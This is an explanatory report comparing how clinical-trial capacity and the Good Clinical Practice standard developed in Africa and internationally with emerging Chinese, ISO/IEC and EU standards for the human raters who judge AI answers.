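The last column shows how unequal the networks were. The southern network started with the least money and raised more than four-fifths of the additional funds. Four of its ten members were South African institutions, including research groups at Cape Town and Stellenbosch. The central network started with less capacity because Congo was acutely short of trained people in every discipline. Grants that require institutions to raise more money themselves will tend to favour those that are already strong.

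These figures come from the networks' own members, who reviewed their reports and presentations in late 2011, about two years after the start. They mostly counted trainees, buildings and grants, which shows what the money bought but not whether the sites ran better trials. "Upgraded" covered a wide range of work. The southern network counted ten upgraded sites but described one clinical research site, two training facilities and basic equipment for most laboratories. Miiro and colleagues planned to track how many PhD graduates stayed in Africa, which would be a better test.

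Some networks lacked systems for tracking progress or received their money late, and the eastern network found it extremely difficult to send funds to Sudan. The western network left out baseline studies, which measure how common a disease is in an area before a trial begins, and had to add them later.

The eastern network also spread skill cheaply. More than 20 trial monitors, who check that a site is following the protocol, visited one another's sites, and each new monitor went with an experienced one. The network could hire them out for a fee. Sponsors often pay contract firms for this monitoring, but in this network the institutions kept the experience.

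A second programme began in 2014 and covered 39 countries. *Strengthening capacity for clinical research in sub-Saharan Africa* (2021) reports that by 2021 it had supported 171 fellows and 232 postgraduate trainees and had given short courses to 9,628 people, or about 24 for every fellow or postgraduate trainee. A short course can teach the rules of GCP, but designing and leading trials takes years of study and practice.

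### Four sites in seven months

COVID-19 vaccines needed testing quickly in 2020, so the Gates Foundation paid several organisations to prepare trial sites in poorer countries. *Enhancing Clinical Trial Sites in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* (Kang, Tadesse and colleagues, 2025) describes the work of one of them, the International Vaccine Institute in Seoul. The institute wanted sites that could enrol 800 to 1,000 people a month and start a trial within four weeks of approval.

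It looked for candidates among institutions it already knew, and gave them a week to fill in a form about their staff, laboratories, past trials and local regulations. It considered six sites. One in Burkina Faso withdrew because of other studies, and one in Indonesia withdrew after the country authorised a vaccine under terms that ruled out new vaccine trials. The remaining four were in Ghana, Mozambique, Nepal and the Philippines.

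All four sites had run randomised trials before, and about 80% of their core staff had training in Good Clinical Practice (GCP). The institute's top priority was a site's ability to meet the deadline, and it could turn down any site that would cost too much or take too long to prepare. But it did not require vaccine experience, and the lead investigators at two of the sites had never run a mid- or late-stage vaccine trial.

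The preparation therefore focused on filling gaps. None of the sites had enough ultra-cold freezer space for the new mRNA vaccines or enough room to process so many people while keeping them apart. The sites put up booths and dividers, repaired empty buildings and wrote missing procedures. Facilities accounted for 32% of the money, site equipment for 29% and staff for only 11%. Freezers and protective clothing cost several times their usual price. In January 2021, a cyclone halted work at the Mozambican site.

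A site that enrols 1,000 people a month needs many more nurses and clerks than it can afford while it waits for a trial. Each of the institute's sites therefore kept only a core team and a list of qualified people it could hire quickly once it had a contract. This saved money, but people on such a list can take other jobs, and they lose practice while they wait.

Independent assessors reviewed the documents, visited the sites and judged all four ready in May 2021, about seven months after the institute had chosen them. All four later ran COVID-19 studies. The project shows how quickly an experienced site can expand, but it provides little evidence about how long a clinic without trial experience would take.

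### What lasted, and what it depended on

The Ghanaian site, the Kintampo Health Research Centre, had been one of the Alliance's 16 centres more than a decade earlier. Others also attracted later support, and at least eight of the 16 belonged to institutions that joined EDCTP's networks. One of these institutions, the Medical Research Council's unit in The Gambia, is now helping to lead a project to strengthen other trial sites across West Africa, according to the International Vaccine Institute's *A path to future preparedness*. The plan is to reach 25 to 30 sites.

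Centres that went into decline would leave fewer records, so these cases can't show how often sites survive. But they suggest that experience attracts funding, which brings more experience. This helps Kintampo but makes it harder for a clinic that has never run a trial to get funding.

The benefits sometimes spread beyond research. Mwangoka and colleagues report that at Bagamoyo in Tanzania, the Alliance's support helped to pay for a new laboratory and a renovated children's ward, and patients who were not in any trial received digital X-rays. *How Clinical Research Can Contribute to Strengthening Health Systems* describes similar benefits from sleeping sickness trials in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where doctors, nurses and technicians taught staff at their own and other hospitals what they had learned about GCP and safe waste disposal.

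Keeping a site ready for trials is harder. Swysen and colleagues warned that the RTS,S laboratories would still need expensive supplies and maintenance contracts after the trial. Trained staff had job offers from drug companies, contract firms, charities and governments. Success in reducing malaria was also a problem, because a site with few cases can't test a malaria vaccine.

*MALVAC 2012 scientific forum* (Vannice, Brown and colleagues, 2012) reports on a 2012 World Health Organization (WHO) forum that discussed these problems. Because phase III trials are infrequent, participants suggested that sites also take on small early trials for steadier work. They also proposed treating the sites as general health research centres, linked to universities that could offer teaching between trials. Mwangoka and colleagues likewise argued that a centre will last only if it works on several diseases.

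In all three programmes, funding provided buildings and equipment fastest, though customs and shipping could cause months of delay. It took longer to develop staff who could lead a trial or check other people's work. Whether those people stayed depended on a steady supply of trials, which neither the sites nor the training programmes controlled.

A rater pool needs no freezers or X-ray machines, so it would not have most of the expenses the Alliance paid for, but it would still have the staffing problem. If a lab kept a dozen skilled Hausa raters to check its AI judge, and a full check took 50 days' work, each person would have about four days of work per check. Even with a check every month, none of them would have full-time work. The pool would need several labs as customers, or its members would need other work that keeps their skills fresh, just as a trial site needs to study more than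 one disease.

### Where trials take place now

Decades of site building have not brought Africa close to a proportionate share of the world's clinical trials. *Working to Make Africa Attractive for Global Clinical Trials* (Cullinan, 2025) reports that Africa has about 18% of the world's people but only 3% of its trials. The goal is to reach 15% by 2035. The World Economic Forum counted 819 trials in Africa among the 20,825 that began in 2023, or 3.9%.

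The share may have risen a little. *Overcoming Vaccine Inequities and Research Gaps in Africa* puts it at 2% before COVID-19, but the estimates may not count the same things, and the 2% that Tilahun and colleagues give comes from a book published in 2012.

The contrast with Asia is much clearer. WHO (2026) counted 822 newly recruiting trials in its African region in 2025 and 31,097 in its Western Pacific region, which includes China and Japan, or about 38 times as many. India alone accounts for almost 10% of the world's trials. The totals include observational studies, in which researchers follow people without giving them a treatment. More Chinese journals, hospitals and funders also now require researchers to register their trials, which could explain part of the gap but probably not all of it.

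China and India show that a country doesn't have to be rich to run many trials. Tilahun and colleagues cite older estimates that a trial in either country could cost a third to a half as much as one in the United States. Costs are also low in much of Africa, so low costs alone do not bring trials to a country.

Within Africa, trials are also concentrated in a few countries. *The precarious state of community engagement in African clinical trials*, a 2026 review, counted over 9,000 in South Africa and over 6,000 in Kenya, but none in Somalia, Djibouti, Eritrea or Libya. Laboratories are also unevenly distributed. In a survey that Tilahun and colleagues cite, 380 laboratories in sub-Saharan Africa met international quality standards, and 91% of them were in South Africa. Thirty-seven of the region's 49 countries had no such laboratory.

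A shortage of trials can also hold back the people who oversee them. Cullinan describes a pilot scheme run by a WHO initiative in which 16 African countries each sent three reviewers to learn how to assess trials. The head of the initiative said there were too few trials for the reviewers to get practical experience.

### When a funder withdraws

South Africa had more trials, laboratories and contract firms than any of its neighbours, but much of its research on HIV and tuberculosis depended on the United States. In early 2025 the US government froze or ended much of its foreign aid. *Impact of US funding cuts and stop work orders on TB services* (Ndjeka, Kubjane and colleagues, 2025) surveyed South African organisations that work on tuberculosis. Of the 24 that replied, 13 had already been affected. Eight reported damage to a total of 14 research grants, worth between $50,000 and $5 million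 per organisation for that year.

At that point, grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of medical research, were mostly still in place, though some renewals were late. The NIH then stopped funding work in South Africa. Liezl Human (2026) reported in *World's largest biomedical research funder lifts ban on South Africa* that many trials halted, many researchers lost their jobs, and the ban lasted nearly 18 months, until a memo of 17 August 2026 lifted it. New grants can pay for new staff, but the people a site spent years training may not return.

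The cuts reached well beyond South Africa. *The Future of the HIV Response* reports that in the first half of 2025 the NIH ended 191 HIV grants, cutting more than $200 million, and disrupted the payments that American institutions pass on to partners abroad. The 2026 review of African trials names the NIH and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, as the funders with the widest reach on the continent, so few other organisations could fill the gap.

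In October, Hull (2026) reported in *Global Health Watch* that the NIH had told its HIV trial networks to hold off on some new studies. The instruction covers any study that has not yet enrolled participants and would run past 30 November 2027, when the networks' current funding expires. A site that trained its staff for one of those studies now has to find them other work or risk losing them.

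## How did countries come to share one standard for clinical trials?

A trial site needs a steady supply of trials, and a company will pay for a trial only if it expects drug regulators to accept the results. Before 1990, acceptance was hard to predict because each country set its own requirements. *Clinical Research in Resource-Limited Settings* traces the push for a common standard to the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's 1964 statement of ethical principles for research on people. Once the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applied the declaration, it had to reject trial data from countries with different ethical and safety standards. A company that wanted to sell a drug in several regions might have to test it again in each.

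### From three regions to 25 members

Regulators and drug industry associations from the United States, Europe and Japan founded the International Conference on Harmonisation (ICH) in April 1990 to agree on common technical rules. They approved the Good Clinical Practice (GCP) guideline in 1996 and completed nearly 30 guidelines in the first ten years, according to ICH's *30th Anniversary Publication*. WHO and Canada took part only as observers.

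Regulators elsewhere could follow these guidelines, but for years they had little say in them. ICH set up a group for cooperating with them in 1999, and in 2011 it let them nominate experts to the groups that write guidelines. In 2015 it became a non-profit association under Swiss law and opened its membership to other regulators and industry bodies. It grew quickly:

| Date | Members | Observers |
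|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 8 | 2 |
| 2016 | 13 | 22 |
| 2018 | 16 | 28 |
| June 2021 | 18 | 33 |
| November 2025 | 25 | 41 |
| June 2026 | 25 | 43 |

China joined the ICH in June 2017 as its eighth regulatory member. Hale reported in *China Joins ICH as Full Regulatory Member, Pledges to Implement Guidelines* that China's regulator wanted to bring foreign drugs to the Chinese market faster and make the country's own drug industry more competitive. Egypt's regulator became the 21st member and the first from Africa, according to Citeline's *Egyptian Agency Becomes First ICH Member From Africa, Get Rights To USP*.

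Nigeria and South Africa followed in November 2025 (RQA, *International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) Assembly Welcomes New Members and Observers*, 2025). The two newest observers, Pakistan and New Zealand, joined in June 2026 (Swissmedic, *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation*, 2026).

A regulator must put three ICH guidelines into effect before it can become a member and vote on others (SBE News, 2025). The three are GCP and the guidelines on testing how long a drug keeps and on manufacturing active ingredients. Nigeria therefore had to accept GCP before it got its first vote, 29 years after ICH approved the guideline.

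### How a guideline becomes law

Once ICH's assembly of members has chosen a topic, a guideline goes through five steps:

1. Experts in a working group agree on a draft, and the group's technical leads sign it.
2. All members, including the industry associations, try to reach consensus on the draft. The regulators then adopt it for public consultation.
3. Each regulator collects comments in its own country or region, and the working group discusses them and revises the text.
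4. The regulators adopt the final version. Industry has no vote at this step.
5. Each regulator puts the guideline into effect at home.

This process takes years. ICH issued a draft of its new guideline on stability testing in April 2025 and published the final version on 26 November 2026, according to RAPS's *ICH adopts Q1 guideline on stability testing* (2026). A recent addition to GCP also took about 19 months to go from draft to final text. Neither period includes the fifth step or the time spent writing the first draft.

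The fifth step matters most in practice, because an ICH guideline has no legal force of its own. In the European Union, a committee of the European Medicines Agency turns each finished guideline into a European one, according to EMA's *International Council on Harmonisation of Technical Requirements*. A 2001 EU directive went further by making GCP part of the law on clinical trials. Egypt's regulator, the Egyptian Drug Authority, adopts ICH guidelines by official notice. Its *Adoption of The International Council for Harmonizations (ICH); Quality Guidelines* (2026) took effect on the day of issue and replaced a version from the year before.

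Each country therefore keeps control of its own law while using nearly the same text as the others. A country can also adopt a guideline late, change it, or enforce it badly.

### Why companies and countries complied

A drug company can't sell a medicine until a regulator approves it, based largely on trial data. If the regulator doesn't trust the data, the company has wasted the money it spent on the trial. Toshiyoshi Tominaga, a Japanese former vice-chair of ICH's assembly, writes in an ICH publication that a company can use one set of data produced under the ICH guidelines to win approval from several authorities.

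A shared standard can save companies a lot of money. In a hypothetical case, a trial costs $50 million and three regions each require their own, for a total of $150 million. *Barriers to the conduct of randomised clinical trials within all disease areas* reports that monitoring under GCP can add 30% to 40% or more to the cost of some trials. If it adds 40%, a single trial that all three regions accept would cost $70 million, saving the company $80 million. Savings like these show why companies helped write a demanding standard and followed it even where no law required it.

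By contrast, a university that compares two old drugs at one hospital pays the extra 40% and saves nothing, because it has no second market to enter.

Governments joined because they hoped to get foreign drugs sooner and help their manufacturers sell abroad. Pakistan's new observer status, for example, should support the country's plans to export more medicines, according to The News' *DRAP joins elite global medicine regulatory forum as ICH observer*.

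Few AI labs face a similar hurdle. A lab can usually release a chatbot in a new language without getting approval for the human judgments used to train it. A common standard for raters might save labs some duplicated work, but a lab that ignored it could usually still sell its product.

### Inspection and mutual recognition

Regulators don't trust one another's work just because they share a written standard. They inspect trial sites and factories to see whether people follow the rules, and each must decide whether to repeat checks a foreign regulator has already made. Under mutual recognition, two authorities accept each other's inspections, tests or approvals as good enough for their own use.

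The clearest recent examples come from drug factories. GMP Publishing's *Report of 2024 Implementation Survey* notes that the European Commission has recognised Singapore's oversight of active-ingredient manufacturers as equivalent to the EU's, effective 15 November 2026. The recognition applies only to imports into the EU.

Cooperation elsewhere has been patchy. In a programme for inspecting ingredient suppliers, regulators readily shared their inspection plans but made only moderate progress on sharing the inspection reports, according to RAPS's *EMA reports on international API inspection sharing effort*. The number of joint inspections fell by half from the previous reporting period. More than three decades after ICH's founding, regulators also still carry out their own inspections abroad. The FDA made more unannounced visits to drug manufacturers in both India and China in the 2026 fiscal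 year than in the year before, according to RAPS's *FDA unannounced foreign inspections in China and India increased in FY 2026*.

A regulator may also accept that a foreign trial was sound but doubt that the results apply to its own population. In 2017, ICH adopted a guideline on trials that span several regions, but East Asian countries apply it differently, according to *Advancing Wider Implementation of Multi-regional Clinical Trials in East Asia*. China generally requires a "bridging study", an extra study in local patients, before it approves a medicine already shown to be safe and effective elsewhere. It can exempt a better treatment for a life-threatening condition. Japan recommends that international trials include enough Japanese participants.

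An AI lab has a similar reason to doubt borrowed ratings on questions of values, however well another lab trained its raters.

### The Trovan trial and shared reviewers in Africa

In 1996, the year ICH approved GCP, the American company Pfizer tested an experimental antibiotic called Trovan during a meningitis epidemic in Kano, in northern Nigeria. About 100 children received Trovan and about 100 received an established antibiotic. Five children died in the Trovan group and six in the other, and some survivors had lasting disabilities. Because the numbers of deaths were similar, the results do not show that Trovan was the more dangerous drug.

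The scandal was mainly about consent and oversight. The hospital had no ethics committee at the time of the trial, and the letter recording ethics approval was written later and backdated. Families said nobody had told them their children were in an experiment. A Nigerian government panel concluded that the trial was illegal. Pfizer denied wrongdoing, saying that parents had consented verbally and that meningitis had caused the deaths and injuries. In 2009 it agreed to a $75 million settlement with Kano State.

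GCP's rule on ethics committees doesn't protect trial participants if the hospital has no committee and the regulator doesn't check. Nigeria was not unusual in lacking these safeguards. Fakier, Singh and Nyirenda recall that when EDCTP began funding trials in sub-Saharan Africa, it found few local bodies able to review them.

The partnership has funded ethics committees since 2005 and later began funding regulators too. It keeps this money separate from its trial grants so that reviewers don't depend on the trials they judge. By 2021 it had made 46 of these grants, worth €15.89 million, or about €345,000 each on average. Some African countries still had no law on clinical trials. One project was drafting legislation for Angola, Cape Verde, Guinea-Bissau, Mozambique, and São Tomé and Príncipe.

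A small country may never have enough trials to keep a full set of specialist reviewers busy, so regional bodies try to pool reviewers across countries. The African Vaccine Regulatory Forum, a network that WHO set up in 2006, brings together regulators and ethics committees from different countries. They train together and work towards a common review process, so that each country does not have to repeat the same assessment. Fakier and colleagues describe a course that prepared members of national ethics boards to train others at home.

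The African Medicines Agency has wider ambitions. African Union states created it by treaty in 2019, but it has operated only since October 2025, according to allAfrica's *L'Agence africaine du médicament franchit une nouvelle étape* (2026). Its seven technical committees started work on 26 October 2026. Cameroon Tribune's *Production de médicaments* reports that one oversees clinical trials and another assesses vaccines and other biological products. The next day the agency opened two centres at its headquarters in Kigali, Rwanda. One will find gaps in regulators' skills and coordinate training, and the other will support local manufacturers, according to allAfrica's *African Medicines Agency Opens Key Regulatory Hubs in Kigali* (2026).

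allAfrica's *African Countries Must Act On the Call to Ratify the Ama Treaty* (2026) reports that 34 of the African Union's 55 states had ratified the treaty by late October. The agency does not replace national regulators, as its director-general, Delese Mimi Darko, notes in The New Times' *Building Africa's Pharmaceutical Future Starts With Regulation* (2026). She also argues that Africa can't sustain a drug industry if manufacturers must go through a separate process in every country. The committees can share out the scientific work, but each government will still decide whether to use it. It is too early to know whether the committees make reviews faster.

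### What changed after countries joined

ICH has paid for three studies of whether regulators follow its guidelines. The latest, in 2024, drew on answers from 19 regulators and 26 drug companies. *ICH survey shows uptick in guideline implementation* (Eglovitch, 2024) reports the results for five medium-priority guidelines on the reporting of side effects, medical terms and the format of drug applications. Among regulators that were neither founding nor standing members, the implementation rate rose from 47% in 2019 to 64% in 2021 and 73% in 2024. Nigeria and South Africa, then still observers, had already implemented GCP.

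The trend is encouraging, though it is unclear exactly which regulators it covers. GMP Publishing gives 2024 results for ten regulators. Nine followed at least 80% of the five guidelines, and the other followed 40%. The average for these ten must be at least 76%, so the 73% figure presumably describes a different group.

Long-standing members do not always follow the guidelines they put into effect. The study also looked at how five founding and standing regulators, including those of the United States, the EU and Japan, handled a selection of lower-priority guidelines. They had put between 86% and 100% of these into effect but adhered to between 28% and 86%. According to RAPS, regulators in the 2021 study fell short for reasons that included too few staff or resources, conflicts with local rules, and a poor understanding of the guideline.

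These studies rely on regulators' reports about themselves and companies' opinions of those regulators. The two mostly matched, which is somewhat reassuring because a company has no obvious reason to overpraise a regulator that makes it repeat work. But the studies measure which rules countries have adopted, and a country can adopt every guideline without attracting any new trials.

*Harmonizing health* comes closer to measuring the effect of joining ICH. It compared how long companies waited to submit new drugs in various countries before and after those countries joined. The delay fell most in China, where patients had faced a long wait for new drugs. *Bridging the new drug access gap between China and the United States* cites a median gap of 3.7 years between a new drug's arrival in the United States or the EU and its arrival in China.

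ICH can't be credited with the whole improvement. China began a major reform of drug approval in August 2015, nearly two years before it joined, according to *Trends and Characteristics of New Drug Approvals in China, 2011–2021*. The old system had strict conditions for starting a trial, slow reviews and too few trained reviewers. *Harmonizing health* acknowledges that a government that joins ICH may be improving its regulator in other ways at the same time.

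Trials of children's medicines show how hard it is to separate the causes. *Pediatric Clinical Trials in Mainland China Over the Past Decade* found that 73.7% of the trials it counted took place between 2016 and 2019, so the surge began before China joined ICH. The government had introduced new incentives and simpler approvals. From 2017, it also told hospitals in a joint trial to base their ethics reviews on the lead hospital's approval instead of starting again. China did not need ICH to introduce this form of mutual recognition among its own hospitals.

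A country doesn't need to be an ICH member to attract trials, either. India, which hosts almost a tenth of the world's trials, was only an observer in 2021. South Africa had more trials than any other African country long before it became a member in November 2025. Companies need confidence that regulators in their main markets will accept the data, and a site can earn that confidence by following GCP even if its government has no vote at ICH.

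### Criticism of GCP and the revisions that followed

The founding members were all from rich countries or regions, and half were industry associations. *Good collaborative practice* (Ward, Shaw and colleagues, 2018) argues that the drug industry's interests drove the adoption of GCP. *Barriers to the conduct of randomised clinical trials* adds that regulators and industry agreed on the monitoring rules without consulting enough academic experts on trial methods.

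ICH has since given regulators the final say over guidelines and admitted many more countries, but the founders still do much of the writing. In May 2021, the eight founding and standing members supplied 441 of the 759 experts in the working groups, or 58%, while observers supplied about 12%. A regulator that can't spare staff to write drafts gains less from a seat in the assembly.

Complaints about paperwork come mostly from researchers who don't work for drug companies. After the EU's 2001 directive, trial costs at Europe's largest independent cancer research network rose by 85% and its number of new trials fell by 63%, according to *Low-risk trials for children and pregnant women threatened by unnecessary strict regulations*. In Germany, the number of academic studies to improve treatment of childhood cancer fell from 33 in 2002 to two in 2017, according to *Academic treatment optimization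 studies in oncology and internal medicine*. The number of drug trials under the directive rose over the same period.

GCP was already five years old when the directive appeared, so the standard alone can't explain these falls. *Activation of Investigator-Initiated Clinical Trials with a Pharmaceutical for Cancer Patients* notes that German university hospitals also faced changes to their legal structure and finances. *The Unintended Consequences of Clinical Trials Regulations* reports a short list from Britain's drug regulator of what the law actually required, including qualified staff, accurate data, confidentiality and documented consent. Many of the other demands on trials came from institutions that read the rules too strictly. *Large simple randomized controlled trials* attributes much of the burden to this practice and suggests that firms paid to run trials may have little interest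 in making them simpler.

That is a fair defence of the text, but a hospital that fears losing its data will keep too many records, and people who write standards should expect this. A standard for human feedback on AI could go wrong in the same way if a few large labs wrote it to suit the staff and systems they already had. A university in Kano might then struggle more to pay for the record-keeping than for the raters.

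It is also unclear how much this work improves trials. *Promoting good health research practice in low- and middle-income countries* credits GCP with raising the quality of trials but says it suits non-commercial ones poorly. *Barriers to the conduct of randomised clinical trials* argues that no empirical evidence supports GCP's widespread adoption. Researchers can hardly settle the question now, because few regulators would accept a drug trial that ignored GCP to provide a comparison.

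Ward and colleagues are more concerned that GCP, while protecting the individual patient, does not require a foreign sponsor to build local capacity, involve the community or let local scientists lead. Research institutes in poor countries can end up as service centres for foreign partners. One of the paper's authors worked for INDEPTH, the network that launched the Malaria Clinical Trials Alliance, so the complaint comes partly from people who had tried to do better. Ward and colleagues propose that partners sign an agreement on money, training, authorship and data, and that ethics committees review it as they review consent forms. They had hoped the 2016 revision of GCP would include something similar, but ICH left it out.

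ICH dealt with the paperwork more directly in its next revision, completed in January 2025. Sponsors should now match their procedures to the risks for participants and the importance of the data, and avoid burdening patients and investigators unnecessarily. For example, a trial that compares two familiar blood pressure drugs should need much less checking than the first test of a new one. In June 2026, ICH added a second annex for trials that take place partly in patients' homes, form part of ordinary care or use existing health records. Eglovitch (2026), in *ICH adopts GCP Annex 2, announces progress on other guidelines*, notes that researchers can now obtain consent by video call. This could help a clinic whose patients live far away, but only if institutions change their existing practices. *Large simple randomized controlled trials* expresses doubt that the revision would do much to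 reduce bureaucracy.

The revision still does not require sponsors to build local capacity. WHO went further in its September 2024 guidance. The guidance covers trials of any health treatment and addresses governments and funders as well as researchers. It recommends that countries maintain permanent systems for running trials, involve communities in planning them, and include people researchers often leave out, such as pregnant women. This meets several of Ward and colleagues' demands. But WHO doesn't license drugs, so a sponsor can ignore its advice on partnership and still win approval.

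## What standards exist for human feedback on AI, and who writes them?

The people who rate AI answers have no international standard comparable to the one drug regulators have shared since 1996 for the people who run clinical trials. The most detailed rules for rating AI answers are in a Chinese national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025. International and European standards bodies cover data labelling more generally, and the United States offers voluntary guidance.

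### China's standard for data annotation

China's market regulator (SAMR) and standards administration (SAC) issued *Cybersecurity technology—Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (GB/T 45674-2025) in April 2025. It applies directly to RLHF because it defines one type of annotation as scoring or ranking several answers to the same prompt. It also separates functional annotation, which trains a model to do tasks, from safety annotation, which trains it to answer safely.

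An appendix gives an example of a safety comparison in which the prompt asks how to download pirated software. The preferred answer refuses, cites China's copyright law and suggests free legal alternatives. The rejected answer warns about viruses, then offers download addresses.

Four kinds of worker handle such an item:

1. An annotator (a rater, in plainer terms) makes the judgment by following written rules.
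2. A reviewer checks its quality and safety.
3. If raters disagree, an arbitrator makes the final decision and keeps a record of it. The arbitrator can also discard the item or send it back.
4. A supervisor spot-checks everyone's work and looks out for problems such as data leaks.

The rater and the reviewer must be different people. Before starting, both must complete training in the rules, the software, typical risks, data security and the law, and then pass an exam. They repeat the training and exam periodically and whenever the rules change significantly. Anyone who fails loses permission to work, at least temporarily. However, the organisation that runs the work can set the exam itself, and the standard doesn't specify a pass mark.

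At least one reviewer must approve every safety item, and the organisation must discard a batch if more than 5% of its safety items fail the safety check. However, the rule counts only the errors that checkers find. Suppose 100 of a batch's 1,000 safety items are wrong. If checkers catch 80, the organisation must discard the batch, but if they catch only 40, the batch passes with 60 errors left after raters correct those 40. The organisation pays the checkers and loses any batch that fails, so it has some reason to prefer lenient checkers. The RTS,S malaria vaccine trial had a better safeguard, because an outside institute sent test slides to its microscopists.

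The standard has stricter requirements for records. For each correction, the organisation must record who made the original judgment, who changed it, what each person wrote and when. It must also keep records of training, exams, task assignments, arbitration and quality checks.

The standard sets no minimum rate of agreement between raters and does not call for organisations to report their rate. It also doesn't specify which languages raters should know, beyond a general rule to assign work according to ability. A lab could therefore follow the standard closely without a buyer knowing whether its raters agreed 60% or 90% of the time.

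### How the final text differs from the draft

Many English-speaking readers will know this standard from its 2024 draft, which the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, translated in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). The final version changed several of the draft's best-known rules:

| | 2024 draft | Final standard |
|---|---|---|
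| Share of safety items | At least 30% of fine-tuning annotation | At least 3% of all annotation |
| Safety items for each type of risk | No number | At least 200 |
| Separation of roles | One role per person in each task | Rater and reviewer must differ |
| Annotation software | Secure, preferably made in China | Secure |
| Checking raters' competence | Question a random sample of raters | Inspect records of training, exams and work |
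| List of harms | Inside the standard | In a separate standard |

The change from 30% to 3% lowers the recommended minimum for large datasets. In a set of a million examples, it would fall from 300,000 safety items to 30,000. For small datasets, the new minimum of 200 items per risk matters more. The separate standard lists 31 risks, which makes 6,200 items if each item covers one risk. A lab with only 10,000 examples would then need 6,200 safety items, about twice the 3,000 that the draft recommended. The 3% share exceeds 6,200 items only in datasets of more than roughly 207,000 examples.

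The change in how assessors check raters is harder to defend. Under the draft, assessors would have interviewed or tested some raters. Now they read the organisation's paperwork and software logs, which can show that a rater passed an exam but not whether the exam was good.

The whole standard, including both numerical minimums, is a recommendation. The letters GB/T mark a recommended national standard, and all 622 new standards in ChemRadar's *Announcement of National Standards of the People's Republic of China* (2025) are in this category. Following a recommended standard is voluntary unless another rule requires it.

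The finished text was also hard to obtain at first. *China introduces three national standards for generative AI services* (2025), a notice from the subscription news service MLex, included it as an attachment in May 2025, but CSET (2025) had still not found a public copy by 19 December, seven weeks after the standard took effect. CSET adds that China's standards body now often delays publishing the full text of such standards for months. These delays make it hard for labs in other countries to copy the standards.

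Other Chinese organisations are already building on the standard. CECC's *面向人工智能的数据标注合规指南* (2025) ("Compliance guide for AI data annotation"), a draft from August, cites the standard and adds advice on collecting, transferring and deleting data. The guide is for organisations that annotate data within China.

### What counts as safe in China

The list of harms is in a companion standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which sets out basic safety requirements for generative AI services. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) contains an English version. Many of the 31 risks it lists would be familiar anywhere, such as sex discrimination, invasion of privacy, defamation and harm to someone's health. Others are political. The first category, violations of "socialist core values", includes inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, encouraging separatism and harming the national image.

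"Safety" in these standards therefore includes political censorship. A rater who follows the list may have to reject an accurate answer because it embarrasses the government. Two careful, well-trained raters, one in Taipei and one in Beijing, could make opposite choices about an answer on Taiwan's status.

The companion standard describes two sets of at least 500 questions each. The model should refuse at least 95% of the questions in one set and no more than 5% of those in the other. The second set has to include questions about China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs", so a lab can't avoid the problem by having its model refuse every political question. Training a model to pass takes people who know which answers the authorities will accept, and foreign raters would probably lack that knowledge.

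The companion standard also has a rare requirement about languages. The main bank of at least 2,000 test questions must cover every language the service supports. But the minimum doesn't rise with the number of languages, so a service with 40 languages could average only 50 questions in each. The pass mark also applies to all languages combined. In a sample of at least 1,000 questions, at least 90% of the model's answers must be free of the listed risks. If 50 of 1,000 questions were in Hausa, a model could fail all of them and still score 95%. A separate pass mark for each language would fix this.

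CSET doubts that the stricter rules are enforceable while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models so quickly. Still, the companion standard has some official standing because it supports the government's registration of AI services that can influence public opinion.

### International standards on labelling and management

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write AI standards through a joint committee called SC 42. As of July 2026, the committee had published 44 standards and had 48 in preparation, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a fact sheet from Luxembourg's government.

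The standard closest to raters' work is ISO/IEC 5259-4, on data quality. Its final draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (2024), has a chapter on labelling. The chapter's headings cover instructions, participants' roles, assigning tasks, controlling the process, and checking and revising results. None of the headings concerns raters' languages or agreement between raters. A shorter chapter covers reinforcement learning.

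The draft also lists protecting annotators' health and well-being among the principles organisations should consider. China's standard has no equivalent, although raters who read violent or abusive text all day need some protection.

The main weakness of ISO/IEC 5259-4 as a standard for human feedback is that it defines good data as data that meets the organisation's own requirements for a particular use. This makes sense for a standard meant to suit any organisation, whether it labels tumours or traffic signs. But a lab with low requirements can meet them with poor ratings, so a buyer would need to see the requirements as well as the claim that the data met them.

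ISO and IEC also have a general standard for how organisations manage AI, ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023. A 2025 companion sets requirements for the outside firms that audit and certify organisations' AI management systems. A certificate shows that a company manages AI in an orderly way, but a company could hold one without anyone having tested whether its Yoruba raters can recognise a dangerous rumour.

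### Europe's late standards

European standards matter more than most because they offer a legal benefit. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that follows a harmonised standard (one that the EU has requested and published in its official journal) is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. Drug companies follow Good Clinical Practice (GCP) for a similar reason.

In May 2023 the European Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on high-risk AI, which includes some systems used as safety components in products. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, the two bodies missed their original deadline of April 2025 and an extended deadline of August 2025. By October 2026 only one harmonised standard had appeared, on quality management for organisations that provide AI systems. The delay was one reason the EU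 postponed its rules for high-risk AI to December 2027 and, for AI built into regulated products, August 2028.

To save time, CEN and CENELEC made what they call an exceptional and temporary change to their procedure. A draft that does well in its public consultation can now skip the final vote, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). Comments from the consultation then go towards the next version of the standard. According to the law firm CMS, critics think a smaller group of drafters and fewer steps weaken the principle of consensus.

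The two drafts most relevant to raters are among those fast-tracked. One covers the quality and governance of datasets, which the European Commission specifically requested, according to its *General FAQ*. The other covers bias. According to Davenport's outline in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, the bias standard has one section on reducing bias in data annotations and another on limiting its effects. Because both are drafts, neither yet requires anything of raters. However, Europe has already published a standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists.

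These standards are for high-risk systems. By October 2026, the Commission had not requested any for the large models behind chatbots, which the EU calls "general-purpose AI models". It points developers to a voluntary code of practice instead. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, but none devoted to raters. Companies that sign it agree to document their models and have a policy for respecting copyright. Those with the most powerful models also agree to assess and reduce severe risks. The Commission presents the code as comparable to a harmonised standard, but following it does not bring the same legal presumption.

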